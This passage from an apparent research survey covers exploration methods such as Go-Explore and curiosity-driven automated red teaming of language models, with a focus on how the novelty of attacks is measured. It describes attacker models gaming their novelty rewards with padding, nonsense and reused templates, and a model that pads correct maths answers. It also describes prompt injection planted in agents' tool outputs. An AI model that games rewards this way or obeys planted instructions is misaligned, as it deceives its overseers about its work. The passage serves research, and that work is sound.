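1. **Choose a stored state.** In most of the 2021 experiments, the chance of choosing a state was proportional to 1/√(C + 1), where C is the number of earlier exploration rounds that passed through it.
2. **Return to it without exploring.** In a simulator, the program can simply reload the saved state.
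3. **Explore from there.** In the Atari games, the agent took 100 random actions, repeating its previous action 95% of the time so that it kept moving in one direction.
4. **Update the archive.** The program adds any new state along with the route to it. If it finds a better route to a known state, it replaces the old one.

The program now uses the visit count to choose where to start, rather than as a reward. No stored state's weight ever reaches zero, so the program can still choose any of them. In the two corridors, the fifth West square would stay in the archive. Even if the program had passed through all fifteen known squares equally often, about one round in fifteen would start there.

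The stored routes are fixed lists of actions, which work only if the game behaves identically every time. A second phase therefore trains a neural network to match their scores under random disturbances. The network first practises from near the end of a stored route, then from earlier points as it improves. In the final tests, the game repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one a quarter of the time.

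Ecoffet and colleagues tested this on eleven Atari games that were hard to explore or that earlier algorithms played worse than people did. Go-Explore beat the average human score on all eleven. The table gives its mean scores on two of the hardest games, in which the player searches many rooms for rare rewards.

| | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier algorithm under the same test rules | 11,618 | 0 |
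| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Go-Explore, no knowledge of the game | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, with knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore without reloading, with knowledge of the game | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The comparison with earlier algorithms is not quite fair, because most of them faced random disturbances throughout training and could not reload saved states. In the last row, Go-Explore did not reload saved states either, and used a trained network to return along the stored route. It still did far better than the earlier algorithms, but that version was given information about the game's layout, so Go-Explore had at least one of these advantages in every row. Even so, the gains are large enough to make a strong case for remembering places and returning to them, and researchers have since applied the idea to language-model agents.

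### What counts as a new place?

An archive that stored every distinct picture would soon become unmanageable. Go-Explore therefore merges similar states into cells, and a state counts as new only if its cell is not yet in the archive. The 2019 version reduced each picture to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels with eight levels of brightness. Pictures that produced the same reduced image belonged to the same cell.

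If the cells are too fine, almost every picture counts as new and the program spends its effort on trivial differences. If they are too coarse, different places merge, and with only one cell nothing is ever new. Ecoffet and colleagues ran into both problems in Pitfall. With eight levels of brightness, the search found 22 of the 255 rooms and no reward, and with sixteen it found up to 30 rooms before running out of memory. They suspect that cells based on images failed because many places in Pitfall look almost identical but require different actions. When they defined cells by the room number and the player's position instead, the search found all 255 rooms.

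The 2021 version without game knowledge adjusts its cells as it goes. It tries different image sizes and brightness levels on a sample of recent pictures and gives each setting a score:

score = H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

H measures how evenly the pictures are spread over the cells and is 1 when they are perfectly even. The number of cells is n, and the target number of cells is T. If T is 100, a setting that spreads the pictures evenly scores 1 with 100 cells and 0.5 with 400.

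This avoids the two extremes, but it cannot determine which differences matter. A television showing random pictures could fill an archive with useless entries if the cells are based on images, but not if they are based on position. The large gap between the third and fourth rows of the table suggests that the choice of cells matters a lot, although in Montezuma's Revenge the program also used knowledge of the game to choose where to start.

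### Has anyone observed detachment?

Ecoffet and colleagues hypothesize that curious agents fail because of detachment and derailment. They illustrate detachment with a hypothetical example of two mazes. In 2019 they also suggested that detachment "may be a large reason why" an older algorithm scored only 100 points on Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore's success doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is right, because the algorithm addresses both problems at once.

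Ecoffet and colleagues had more direct evidence of derailment from a simulated task in which a robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a shelf. A comparison agent with a bonus of 1/√n, using the same cells as Go-Explore, never earned the task reward in two billion frames. The arm touched and grasped the object in all 20 runs they examined, but in 18 the count for grasping was at most a tenth of the count for touching. The low count gave grasping a high bonus, so the agent still had a strong incentive to grasp but could not do it reliably. That fits derailment, though grasping is hard to learn for other reasons too. It does not fit detachment, in which the incentive to return has gone.

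Two experiments by other researchers come closer to showing detachment. In *PC-PG* (2020), the agent's first action took it into one of two chains, where nine out of ten actions at every step led to a dead end. One chain ended in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2. An agent with an RND bonus typically reached the end of one chain, then settled into almost fixed behaviour and failed to explore the other. On chains of 5, 10 and 15 steps, it found the better reward in 40%, 50% and 55% of 20 runs, about what choosing between the chains at random would give. A method that keeps a collection of its past policies succeeded every time. However, the task reward of 2 may have helped keep the agent in the worse chain, so the failure may not be due to curiosity alone.

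In *BeBold*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) removed the task reward and started agents at the junction of four corridors with lengths of 40, 10, 30 and 10. Over four runs, an agent with a count-based bonus (1/n, without the square root) visited the corridors an average of 66,000, 8,000, 23,000 and 13,000 times, respectively. Longer corridors have more squares, so some imbalance is natural. On a measure of evenness with a maximum of 2, visits in proportion to length would score about 1.75, but this agent averaged only 1.06.

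Zhang and colleagues' own bonus rewards only the step from a familiar state s to a less familiar state s′:

r = max(1/n(s′) − 1/n(s), 0)

In the West corridor, moving between squares with equal counts would earn nothing, while the first step onto the sixth square would earn 1 − 1/100 = 0.99. A long corridor therefore has no advantage over a short one. With this bonus, the agent made between 25,000 and 29,000 visits to each corridor and scored 1.97 for evenness. (Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that noise can still attract it.)

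Both experiments show curious agents neglecting places they could have explored. Neither shows the full sequence of detachment, in which an agent partly explores a place, leaves it and forgets the way back. Detachment is therefore a plausible explanation with partial support, but later work often treats it as established. For example, *Curiosity-driven Exploration in Sparse-reward Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Gajane, 2023) takes it as the starting point for adding a Go-Explore step to a curiosity reward.

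### Fading rewards and narrowing behaviour

Novelty collapse means that a search stops producing new things. The novelty reward may fade everywhere the agent can readily reach, leaving only the task reward or random actions to guide it. Or the agent's behaviour may narrow while plenty of novelty reward remains elsewhere. The agent with the two chains narrowed in this way, since the chain it neglected was still unfamiliar and would have earned a high bonus. Tava's attackers also narrowed, and they had no novelty reward to fade.

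A faded reward and narrowed behaviour need different remedies. If the reward has faded, making the agent's behaviour more varied does not restore a reward for it to pursue. If behaviour has narrowed, a larger bonus has no effect until the agent happens to collect it. One way to tell which has happened is to compute the bonus for states that the agent could reach but no longer visits. A high bonus suggests that behaviour has narrowed.

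Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, address fading by giving the agent two memories. A short-term memory covers only the current episode and starts empty each time. Its reward is roughly 1/√n, where n now counts how often the agent has met similar states in this episode. A lifetime measure α, based on the RND error, then multiplies this reward:

r = r_episode · min(max(α, 1), 5)

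The multiplier is 1 for familiar states and can rise to 5 for unusually new ones. Since it never falls below 1, the first visit to a place in each episode always earns a reward. After 10,000 trips through a corridor, an ordinary count-based bonus would be 0.01 per square, while the short-term reward would still be about 1. The agent therefore still has a reason to cross familiar ground to reach unexplored areas.

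A curiosity reward that never fades keeps influencing the agent. Badia and colleagues handle this by training one network to follow several policies, each with a different weight on curiosity, including one with a weight of zero that pursues only the task. Their agent averaged 8,400 points on Pitfall, but its tests didn't include the repeated actions that made Go-Explore's tests harder.

The short-term memory restores the agent's incentive to return, but it doesn't store the route, so the agent can still forget the way or derail. It can also reward the agent for visiting places it already knows. If all the states in an episode are unlike one another, the agent earns about 60 for visiting sixty familiar states, but at most 50 for visiting ten new ones.

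## How is the novelty of an attack measured?

A novelty reward for text has to measure how similar a new attack is to earlier ones. A program can count how often an agent has visited each square of a maze, but counting is of little use for attacks because a language model can keep rewording one request without writing exactly the same text twice. Which attacks earn the reward depends on the kind of similarity it measures.

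### Curiosity-driven red teaming, term by term

Hong and colleagues gave their attacker this reward for each attack:

reward = R(y) − β · log(π(x|z) / π₀(x|z)) − λ_E · log π(x|z) + λ_B · B_BLEU(x) + λ_C · B_cos(x)

The attacker receives a prompt z and writes an attack x with probability π(x|z), and the target replies with y. π₀ is again the attacker before training.

R(y) is the judged success, which is a hate-speech classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is toxic. The term with β is the usual KL penalty, written here for a single attack.

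The term with λ_E is an entropy bonus, which encourages randomness by giving a larger reward to attacks that the attacker was unlikely to write. Hong and colleagues used a weight of 0.01, so the bonus adds about 0.07 for an attack with a probability of one in a thousand and about 0.14 for one in a million. The KL penalty also contains −log π(x|z), but its weight was only 0.001, so most of the reward for randomness comes from the entropy bonus, which also lets the attacker move away from its starting model.

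This bonus doesn't compare an attack with earlier ones, so an attack whose probability stays the same gets the same bonus the thousandth time as it did the first. Only the last two terms make that comparison.

B_BLEU uses SelfBLEU, an adaptation of BLEU, which scores machine translations by comparing them with human ones. Roughly, SelfBLEU measures the share of n-word sequences in a new attack that also occur in earlier attacks. B_BLEU adds up the scores for several values of n and reverses the sign, so reusing old phrases lowers the attacker's reward.

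B_cos does something similar with embeddings. Hong and colleagues print it as:

B_cos(x) = − Σ φ(x) · φ(x′) / (‖φ(x)‖² ‖φ(x′)‖²)

Here φ(x) is the embedding of x, and the sum runs over every earlier attack x′. The formula differs from cosine similarity in that it squares the lengths of the embeddings. If two identical texts have embeddings of length 2, their cosine similarity is 1, but this formula gives 4/16, or 0.25. Squaring makes no difference if the model always produces embeddings of length 1, as many do.

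The sum matters more, because with a thousand earlier attacks at an average similarity of 0.3, B_cos would be −300, and a judge's score of at most 1 would hardly affect the total reward. Hong and colleagues probably used an average, since they justify the weight of 1.0 on each novelty term by saying that these terms range from 0 to 1, like the judge's score. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also describes the reward as an average over the history, and its own version uses ordinary cosines. On that reading, the attacker's reward falls as the new attack's average cosine similarity to past attacks rises.

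### What the reward changed

The attacker was GPT-2, a model from 2019, in a version with only 137 million parameters. Hong and colleagues gave it two kinds of task:

- In text continuation, it saw the first four words of a film review and added a few more. The target, another GPT-2 trained further on film reviews, then continued the text. Each run produced about 100,000 attacks.
- In instruction following, it saw three ordinary instructions and wrote a fourth. The targets were a GPT-2 trained to follow instructions and Dolly-v2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Each run produced about 40,000 attacks, and the reward included a penalty for gibberish.

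The researchers compared the full reward with four baselines. One used reinforcement learning with only judged success and the KL penalty, and another added a reward for varied replies from the target. The other two only prompted the attacker, one with an instruction and the other with an instruction and examples of earlier attacks. To compare sets of different sizes, the researchers repeatedly drew 100 successful attacks at random from each set and measured the variety of each sample.

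In text continuation, the full reward produced about as many toxic replies as the other reinforcement-learning methods, from a much more varied set of attacks. In instruction following it did better on both counts. Hong and colleagues suggest that successful attacks are harder to find in that task, so exploring more also helps the attacker succeed. (The method also drew 196 replies that a judge counted as toxic from a Llama 2 chat model.)

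Hong and colleagues then used the text-continuation task to test which parts of the reward mattered. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often, made the attacks more varied, but far less so than the full reward did. The entropy bonus alone slightly improved success and embedding variety and left SelfBLEU unchanged. The novelty terms increased variety, and all three bonuses together increased it most. They conclude that remembering past attacks is more effective than adding randomness.

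Some of this improvement is to be expected, because the reward is based on SelfBLEU and embedding distance, the same two measures used to evaluate variety. The most informative result is that the SelfBLEU reward also raised embedding variety, which it does not directly target.

The role of the KL penalty is less clear. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RedRFT*, reimplemented the method alongside four others, with GPT-2 as both attacker and target. Removing the penalty barely changed the combined score for toxicity and novelty. Removing both the penalty and LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added parameters, made the score much lower. Zheng and colleagues call both necessary, but the removal of LoRA alone could explain the drop equally well.

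### Counting effectively distinct attacks

An average similarity can hide a lot of repetition. Suppose an attacker writes fifty copies of one attack and fifty copies of an unrelated one. About half of all pairs have a cosine similarity of 0 and the rest have a similarity of 1, so the average is about 0.5. A hundred different attacks, each with a similarity of 0.5 to all the others, have about the same average.

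The Vendi score separates these two cases. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, designed it as an estimate of how many effectively distinct items a set contains. One puts the similarities between all n texts into a square table, with 1s on the diagonal, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of this table describe how the set's variation divides among independent directions, and they add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

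Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ · log λᵢ)

For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is 0.9, they are 0.95 and 0.05:

Vendi = exp(−0.95 · log 0.95 − 0.05 · log 0.05) = exp(0.199) ≈ 1.22

If s is 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.55 and 0.45 and the score is about 1.99. A pair of texts therefore counts as little more than one text if they are near-copies and as almost two if they are almost unrelated. In the larger example, the set with fifty copies of each of two attacks scores exactly 2, while the set of a hundred moderately similar attacks scores about 19.

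The score works with any suitable measure of similarity, including shared word sequences. Zhao and colleagues used both kinds when they reran the method against the instruction-following GPT-2, with three runs for each version. Higher values in the table mean more variety, so they reversed SelfBLEU. They also rescaled the Vendi scores, which would otherwise be at least 1.

| | Success and KL penalty only | Curiosity-driven red teaming |
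|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 88.5% | 86.8% |
| SelfBLEU, reversed | 0.037 | 0.570 |
| Mean cosine distance | 0.031 | 0.360 |
| Vendi score from word sequences | 0.004 | 0.526 |
| Vendi score from embeddings | 0.010 | 0.076 |

Without the novelty terms, the attacks were nearly identical, with an average similarity of about 0.97. Adding the terms hardly changed the success rate but sharply raised every measure of variety. The Vendi score rose about 130-fold for word sequences but only about eightfold for embeddings. This gap suggests that the wording changed much more than the meaning, although the two scales are not directly comparable.

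Zhao and colleagues also compared two versions of their novelty reward. One used an attack's average similarity to all earlier attacks, and the other used only the 16 most similar ones. The first version had the higher mean cosine distance (0.411 against 0.391) but scored lower on the other three measures of variety. The differences on the two embedding measures are within the variation between runs, while those on the two wording measures are larger. This illustrates why a study should not judge an attacker's variety only by the measure used in its reward.

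### Three harmless requests

The table uses the example of the cooking assistant with the secret soup recipe to show what each measure misses. It compares two new requests with an original. The word-pair counts are exact, while the embedding similarities are invented but plausible values for a model trained to recognise similar meaning.

| Request | Word pairs shared with the original | Embedding similarity to the original |
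|---|---|---|
| Original: "Write a bedtime story in which a chef recites the soup recipe" | – | – |
| Paraphrase: "Tell a fairy tale where some cook reads out how to make soup" | 0 of 12 | 0.8 |
| Same template, new topic: "Write a bedtime story in which a pilot recites the landing checklist" | 7 of 11 | 0.4 |

Word overlap scores the paraphrase as entirely new and the request about the pilot as mostly old, while embeddings give the opposite result. But all three requests use the same strategy of hiding the question inside a story.

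A request that uses a new strategy can score lower than either the paraphrase or the pilot request. "Translate the soup recipe into French" shares two of its five word pairs with the original, so by word overlap it is less novel than the paraphrase. Its embedding would probably also be closer to the original's than the pilot request's would be, because it is still about the soup.

Hong and colleagues combined the two measures, which reduces the reward for using either trick alone. An attacker can still earn both rewards by changing the wording and the topic together.

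*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) gives an example of paraphrases scoring as more diverse than different content. It compares two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. One set describes different situations, such as the couple leaving the dog at home, while the other mostly restates the same morning or evening walk. Reversed SelfBLEU gave the repetitive set the higher diversity score (0.593 against 0.486). A Vendi score computed from embeddings ranked the sets more sensibly, with 2.69 for the varied set and 1.92 for the repetitive one.

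### Variety of form and variety of content

Hong and colleagues chose their two novelty terms partly because of an earlier study of how to measure variety, Tevet and Berant's *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020). The study distinguishes form (how something is said) from content (what is said). For example, "everything", "nothing" and "why do you care?" are answers to "What did I miss?" that differ in both form and content, while five ways of saying "not much" differ only in form.

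Tevet and Berant tested whether measures could distinguish sets of responses that differ in content from sets that differ only in wording. They asked paid workers to write five responses to the same text, with content and structure as different as possible. Each worker then picked one of these responses and rephrased it five times without changing its meaning. This gave 200 sets for each of three tasks, half with high variety of content and half with low.

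Other workers rated each set's variety from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set. For each measure, Tevet and Berant then found the cut-off that best separated the two kinds of set. The table gives the share of sets that each cut-off classified correctly. Guessing would give 50%. "Distinct word sequences" is the proportion of word sequences in a set that are unique, and Sentence-BERT is an embedding model from 2019.

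| | Distinct word sequences | Sentence-BERT distance | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story endings | 77% | 90% | 95% |
| Replies in a dialogue | 67% | 79% | 81% |
| Completions of three-word prompts | 68% | 81% | 89% |

Embedding-based measures did much better than those based on word sequences, and people did best. Tevet and Berant describe people as substantially better than any automatic measure, which fits the results for prompt completion. In the dialogue task, however, people led Sentence-BERT by only two points, which could easily be due to chance with 200 sets.

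People may have trouble judging form separately from content. Tevet and Berant asked workers to rate only the variety of form, which was supposed to be about equal in the two kinds of set, but the ratings still distinguished the two kinds of dialogue set with 79% accuracy. Either the forms differed or the workers could not ignore the content.

A second test used sets of texts that language models wrote at different temperatures. The word-sequence measure followed temperature more closely than human judgments did, with a rank correlation of 0.89 against 0.81 for dialogue and 0.91 against 0.79 for prompt completions. Tevet and Berant infer that temperature mainly changes the form of a text. If that also holds for attackers, raising the temperature would mostly produce rewordings of their existing attacks.

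### What has changed since 2020?

Later work confirms that embeddings capture content better than word overlap does. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 diversity measures against GPT-4o's ratings, using sentences written by three language models. For the sentences from GPT-4-turbo, SelfBLEU matched GPT-4o's judgment of which of two sets was more varied only 48% of the time, no better than guessing. A Vendi score computed from embeddings matched it 81% of the time.

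The difference came mainly from low-quality text, such as nonsensical or scrambled sentences. SelfBLEU agreed with GPT-4o only 28% of the time on such text, compared with 74% on good sentences. The mean cosine distance between embeddings was also higher for grammatical but nonsensical sentences (0.42) than for ordinary ones (0.27), so a reward based on it could encourage an attacker to write nonsense.

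In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) applied an embedding-free measure to Tevet and Berant's data. A language model processes the responses in order, and the measure is based on how surprising the last one is, given the earlier ones. If the earlier responses make the last one easy to predict, the set is repetitive. Random text would always be surprising, much like the noisy television, so the measure multiplies the surprise by a score for how plausible the responses are individually.

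This correction worked on pure noise. But when Khoriaty and colleagues used the newer of two scoring models, a set of scrambled texts still scored higher (0.29) than a coherent set with the same number of themes (0.19). On Tevet and Berant's prompt completions, the measure classified 85% of the sets correctly, compared with 90% for the 2019 embedding model. Khoriaty and colleagues also found a flaw in the test. The sets with low variety often rephrase one dramatic ending, and a language model assigns such an ending a lower probability than an ordinary one, so the two kinds of set differ in more than their variety.

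The more serious challenge is to averaging distances. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 ways of turning embeddings into a single score. They built collections of 10,000 items that differed in how many categories they contained, how evenly the items were spread across those categories, or how far apart the categories were. They then checked whether each score ranked the collections correctly.

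On sentences from Wikipedia, Graph Entropy scored best, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the true order. It builds a network from the embeddings and computes an entropy from the network's structure. The Vendi score reached 0.77. Mean pairwise distance did worse than both, and Su and colleagues advise against using it at all.

That advice applies to average cosine novelty, which rewards each attack for its contribution to the same quantity. It also applies to the studies by Bullwinkel and colleagues and by Tava, which used mean distance to measure how much attackers narrow their range of attacks. Their main conclusion probably still holds, because the example with two repeated attacks suggests that mean distance tends to overstate variety. But an attacker's range could narrow considerably without the measure showing it.

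Su and colleagues used the topics of Wikipedia articles as their categories. A score that does well on their test is good at detecting a range of topics, but an attacker could produce that range by reusing one story template for soup, landings and tax returns. The benchmark contains no attacks, so it cannot show which score best detects new strategies.

The choice of embedding model can matter as much as the choice of score. In the benchmark, mean pairwise distance did poorly with one embedding model and reasonably well with another. *emb-diversity* (2026), which presents a measuring tool from the same group, gives a clearer example, using about 800 essays by people and 800 by language models on the same topics. An embedding model for meaning gave almost the same mean distance for both, 0.825 for people and 0.824 for language models. An embedding model for style gave 0.348 for people and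 only 0.089 for language models.

### Can a language model judge variety?

A language model can read a whole set of texts and follow an instruction to ignore rewording, but it has biases of its own. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more varied, it chose the second set 87% of the time, even though they had shuffled the order. When they asked it to score each set separately instead, it agreed with trained human raters on 81% of 70 pairs. The raters agreed only moderately with one another, so a much higher figure may not be achievable.

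*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) reports that a language-model judge and human raters are "highly correlated" when they compare two systems. Both preferred the same system in 16 of the 18 comparisons, but the correlation calculated from the 18 pairs of scores is only about 0.4. The judge was therefore fairly reliable at identifying the more varied system, but much less reliable at estimating the size of the difference. A novelty reward also depends on that size.

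Learned judges may still improve on cosine distance. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated sets of five stories by three systems, and a learned diversity reward matched their ranking of the systems better than cosine distance did. The match was imperfect, possibly because people give badly written stories lower diversity ratings even when the stories differ. Tevet and Berant had noticed this in their pilot studies and told their raters to ignore quality. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports a similar tendency in language models, with GPT-4o mini often rating low-quality text as less varied.

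In red teaming, this bias would lower the novelty reward for gibberish, but it could also lower the reward for a clumsy attack that exposes a new failure.

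## How can an attack look new without finding anything new?

Every measure in the previous section scores text, and in red teaming the attacker writes that text. It can therefore raise its own novelty score at any time by changing something that makes no difference to the target, much as the agent with the remote control could call up a new random picture at any moment.

### Random words instead of random pictures

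Suppose the bedtime-story request works on the cooking assistant. The attacker can keep the request and put an unrelated question in front of it, first about the moons of Jupiter and then about the price of umbrellas. If the assistant recites the recipe each time, the judge reports a failure for each differently worded attack, even though they all exploit the same gap.

A rough calculation shows how much this can earn. The original request has 12 words and therefore 11 word pairs, all of which are old if the attacker simply repeats it. Putting 11 new words in front adds 11 new pairs, so only half of the pairs are now old. For embeddings, one can picture the arrow for a padded attack as the sum of an arrow of length 1 for the request and an arrow of length k for the padding, with all the different arrows at right angles. Two attacks with the same request and different padding then have this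 similarity:

cos = 1 / (1 + k²)

The similarity is 1 without padding, 0.5 if the padding counts as much as the request (k = 1), and 0.2 if it counts twice as much. Real embeddings don't combine this neatly, but heavier padding should generally increase the reward. A reward based on average similarity also need not shrink as the history grows. With k = 1 and fresh padding each time, the thousandth attack has an average similarity of 0.5 to the history, the same as the tenth.

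An agent in the maze loses some of its task reward when it watches television, because it isn't walking towards the exit. An attacker, however, can pad an attack that already works and collect the rewards for success and novelty in full. A high success rate is therefore no evidence that the attacks differ in any meaningful way.

The noisy television traps agents whose curiosity reward is a prediction error, whereas the usual novelty rewards for text measure only distance from stored texts. Most remedies for noisy televisions therefore don't apply. Subtracting noise requires a prediction error, and rewarding progress requires a forecast that can improve. Inverse-dynamics features would not help either, because they keep whatever the agent controls, and the attacker controls every word. Choosing features is a problem in both settings. The similarity measure has to ignore differences that don't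 matter, and those are hard to specify in advance.

### Nonsense and unfinished sentences

The cheapest variation is text that means nothing. Random letters share no word sequences with earlier attacks, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that nonsense can raise embedding distance too. In their instruction-following tasks, Hong and colleagues therefore added a gibberish penalty to the reward:

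G(x) = −P(x is gibberish)

A public detector estimates the probability that an attack is gibberish, a category that includes random keystrokes, real words in a meaningless order, and sentences with bad grammar. If that probability is 1, the attack's reward drops by a full point, the same amount that a certain success adds. Hong and colleagues found the penalty easy to avoid, and most of the attacks did.

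They applied it to every attacker they trained, with or without novelty terms, because they wanted requests that a real user might write. They don't report a run without it, so their experiment doesn't show how much nonsense the novelty reward would have caused.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) reran curiosity-driven red teaming as a baseline in later work at OpenAI. They kept Hong and colleagues' weights for the novelty terms and the entropy bonus and added a length penalty, but they don't mention a penalty for gibberish. The attacks scored as more varied than those of an attacker trained on success alone, but the researchers found them "fairly uniform to the human eye".

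The published examples are strings of keywords, mostly joined by underscores. The attacker wrote the same string for two unrelated goals, and only the last few words changed between its first and tenth attempts.

This is a small sample, and the rerun may not do the method justice:

- The history held only the last ten batches of attacks, while Hong and colleagues stored all of them.
- Success rates differed widely between the three runs, so at least one run may have gone badly.
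- In their prompt-injection tests, Beutel and colleagues had each attacker always write its most likely text. If they did so here too, an attacker that varied its attacks during training could still look uniform.

The measure was partly right, since it rated the curious attacker as much less varied than an untrained one. The example is a better warning about small gains in a diversity score than about curiosity rewards in general.

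A gibberish detector can remove keyword strings like these, but it lets through fluent text that has no purpose. It also let through some unfinished sentences. Hong and colleagues noticed that their curious attacker sometimes stopped mid-sentence when the target was Dolly. Dolly had been trained to follow instructions, but it tended to continue whatever text it received. In a harmless version, a user types "The secret soup starts with two onions and", and the cooking assistant continues the recipe.

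This is a real weakness, and finding it once is useful. But the attacker can start the sentence with carrots or leeks instead and earn the novelty reward again for the same failure mode. (Some of the unfinished sentences may have a duller cause, such as a limit on length, because attackers without the novelty terms also broke off at times.)

### Padding

Beutel and colleagues report that adding arbitrary text was an easy way for their attacker to increase diversity. They objected that the resulting attacks were less meaningfully different. They also considered short, simple attacks more valuable to find, since real people are more likely to come across them. Their length penalty multiplies the rest of the reward by a factor that depends on the attack's length:

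| Length of the attack | Factor |
|---|---|
| Up to 100 | about 1 |
| 150 | 0.75 |
| 200 or more | about 0.5 |

Beutel and colleagues' length penalty doesn't reduce the reward for attacks up to a length of 100, probably in characters, judging by the attacks they print. For longer attacks, it multiplies the reward by a factor that falls to 0.5 at a length of 200 and stays there, because rewards close to zero made training worse. Padding can therefore still raise the reward for a very long attack if it more than doubles the other parts of the reward. They used the penalty in all their experiments, so they have no comparison that would show how much padding it prevented.

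A length penalty limits how much padding an attacker can use, but a few irrelevant words may be enough to make an attack look new. Some goals in the prompt-injection experiment were harmless, such as getting an assistant to name a capital city its user hadn't asked about. For Australia and Denmark, the tenth attempts by the attacker with the most elaborate diversity reward made almost the same request but ended with different slangy remarks about seeing the AI perform.

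The same thing happens when researchers reward diversity in ordinary language-model training. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, a model trained on school mathematics problems earned one reward for a correct final answer and another if its responses to the same problem had different embeddings. It learned to give the correct answer and then add random material. For example, after correctly counting someone's gold and silver coins, it began an unrelated problem about powers of five.

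The researchers tried to stop this by multiplying the diversity reward by the cosine similarity between the problem and the response, so that irrelevant text would earn less. The model then padded its responses with superficially relevant text. For example, it correctly worked out how many hours Bobby spent on breaks at the office, then invented and solved a problem about walking Bobby's dog.

The padding stopped when they replaced the check on the final answer with a reward model that scored the whole response. They give one example of each trick and no counts, so it is unclear how common the padding was.

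Most judges in red teaming resemble the check on the final answer. They assess whether the target's reply is a failure, not whether the attack needed all its words. One difference is that the target reads the padding, which could distract it and make the attack fail. That would discourage padding, but the next experiment suggests that the effect can be very small.

### Which measure rewards which trick?

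The most direct evidence comes from prompt injection. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to plant instructions in the tool outputs that an AI agent reads. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the planted request. The researchers left out the KL penalty because it restricted the attacker. Without a novelty reward, the attacker tended to settle on a single pattern for every request.

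They then trained more attackers, each with an added reward for low similarity under a different measure. The four measures were BLEU, the similarity of whole-text embeddings, BERTScore (which matches individual words by their embeddings), and a rating by GPT-4o-mini. In the table, lower similarity means more variety, and the first row shows scores for the requests without any attack added.

| Added reward | BLEU | BERTScore | Embedding | GPT-4o-mini | Attack success rate |
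|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Bare requests) | 0.01 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 31% |
| None | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| BERTScore | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| BLEU and embedding | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

Each attacker greatly improved its score on the measure it trained on, except on BERTScore, where all the values lie close together. The attacks still succeeded almost as often. But when Wen and colleagues read them, they found the same underlying strategy each time. The attacker with the BLEU reward had changed capitalization and reworded its instructions. The attacker with the embedding reward had put random, irrelevant questions, like the ones about Jupiter and umbrellas, in front of an unchanged attack.

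The other columns show which measures can expose each trick. Embedding similarity exposed the rewording, rising from 0.65 to 0.72. Fewer measures exposed the irrelevant questions, which lowered BLEU and embedding similarity and cut GPT-4o-mini's rating from 0.96 to 0.01, although the core of the attack had not changed. When GPT-4o-mini's rating was itself the reward, the attacker brought it down to zero while embedding similarity stayed at 0.66. A language model that reads the attacks is therefore not a safe check unless its instructions tell it to ignore padding, and even those instructions may not be enough.

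Combining BLEU with embeddings, as Hong and colleagues had done, gave the lowest embedding similarity, 0.18, compared with 0.27 for the bare requests. The attacks had to convey those requests, so much of the extra variety must have come from the text around the requests.

Wen and colleagues don't say how many attacks they read, and they print examples only for the BLEU and embedding rewards, so it is less clear what the other attackers were doing. The novelty rewards apparently changed only the wording of the attacks, but training from a different random seed sometimes produced an attacker with a different strategy.

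Researchers who reward diversity in other kinds of training have added safeguards. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) points out that on hard problems it is much easier to be different than to be correct. Its method caps the diversity reward and gives it only for correct solutions. This stops a model from sacrificing correctness for variety, but it would not have stopped the model that solved the coin problem before padding its response, or Wen and colleagues' attackers, which succeeded at least 97% of the time.

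*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) rewards diversity only above a quality threshold and adds penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and faulty formatting. These penalties block some tricks, but a short irrelevant question in the right language would avoid all three. It might still fail the quality threshold, depending on how the reward model treated irrelevant text.

Another approach is to train the similarity measure itself. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned measure that is meant to ignore differences in wording. It improved both quality and variety in creative writing, instruction following and competition mathematics. Those tasks are less adversarial than red teaming, though, and the measure could still fail against an attacker that is rewarded for finding cases the measure gets wrong.

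### One template, many topics

An attacker can also reuse a strategy without adding nonsense or padding. Beutel and colleagues gave their attacker many different goals, partly to keep its attacks diverse. They found that attacks with different goals could still follow a very similar pattern, such as asking for a satirical newspaper column about the goal. The request about the pilot reused the bedtime story in the same way. Neither a gibberish detector nor a length penalty would discourage such attacks.

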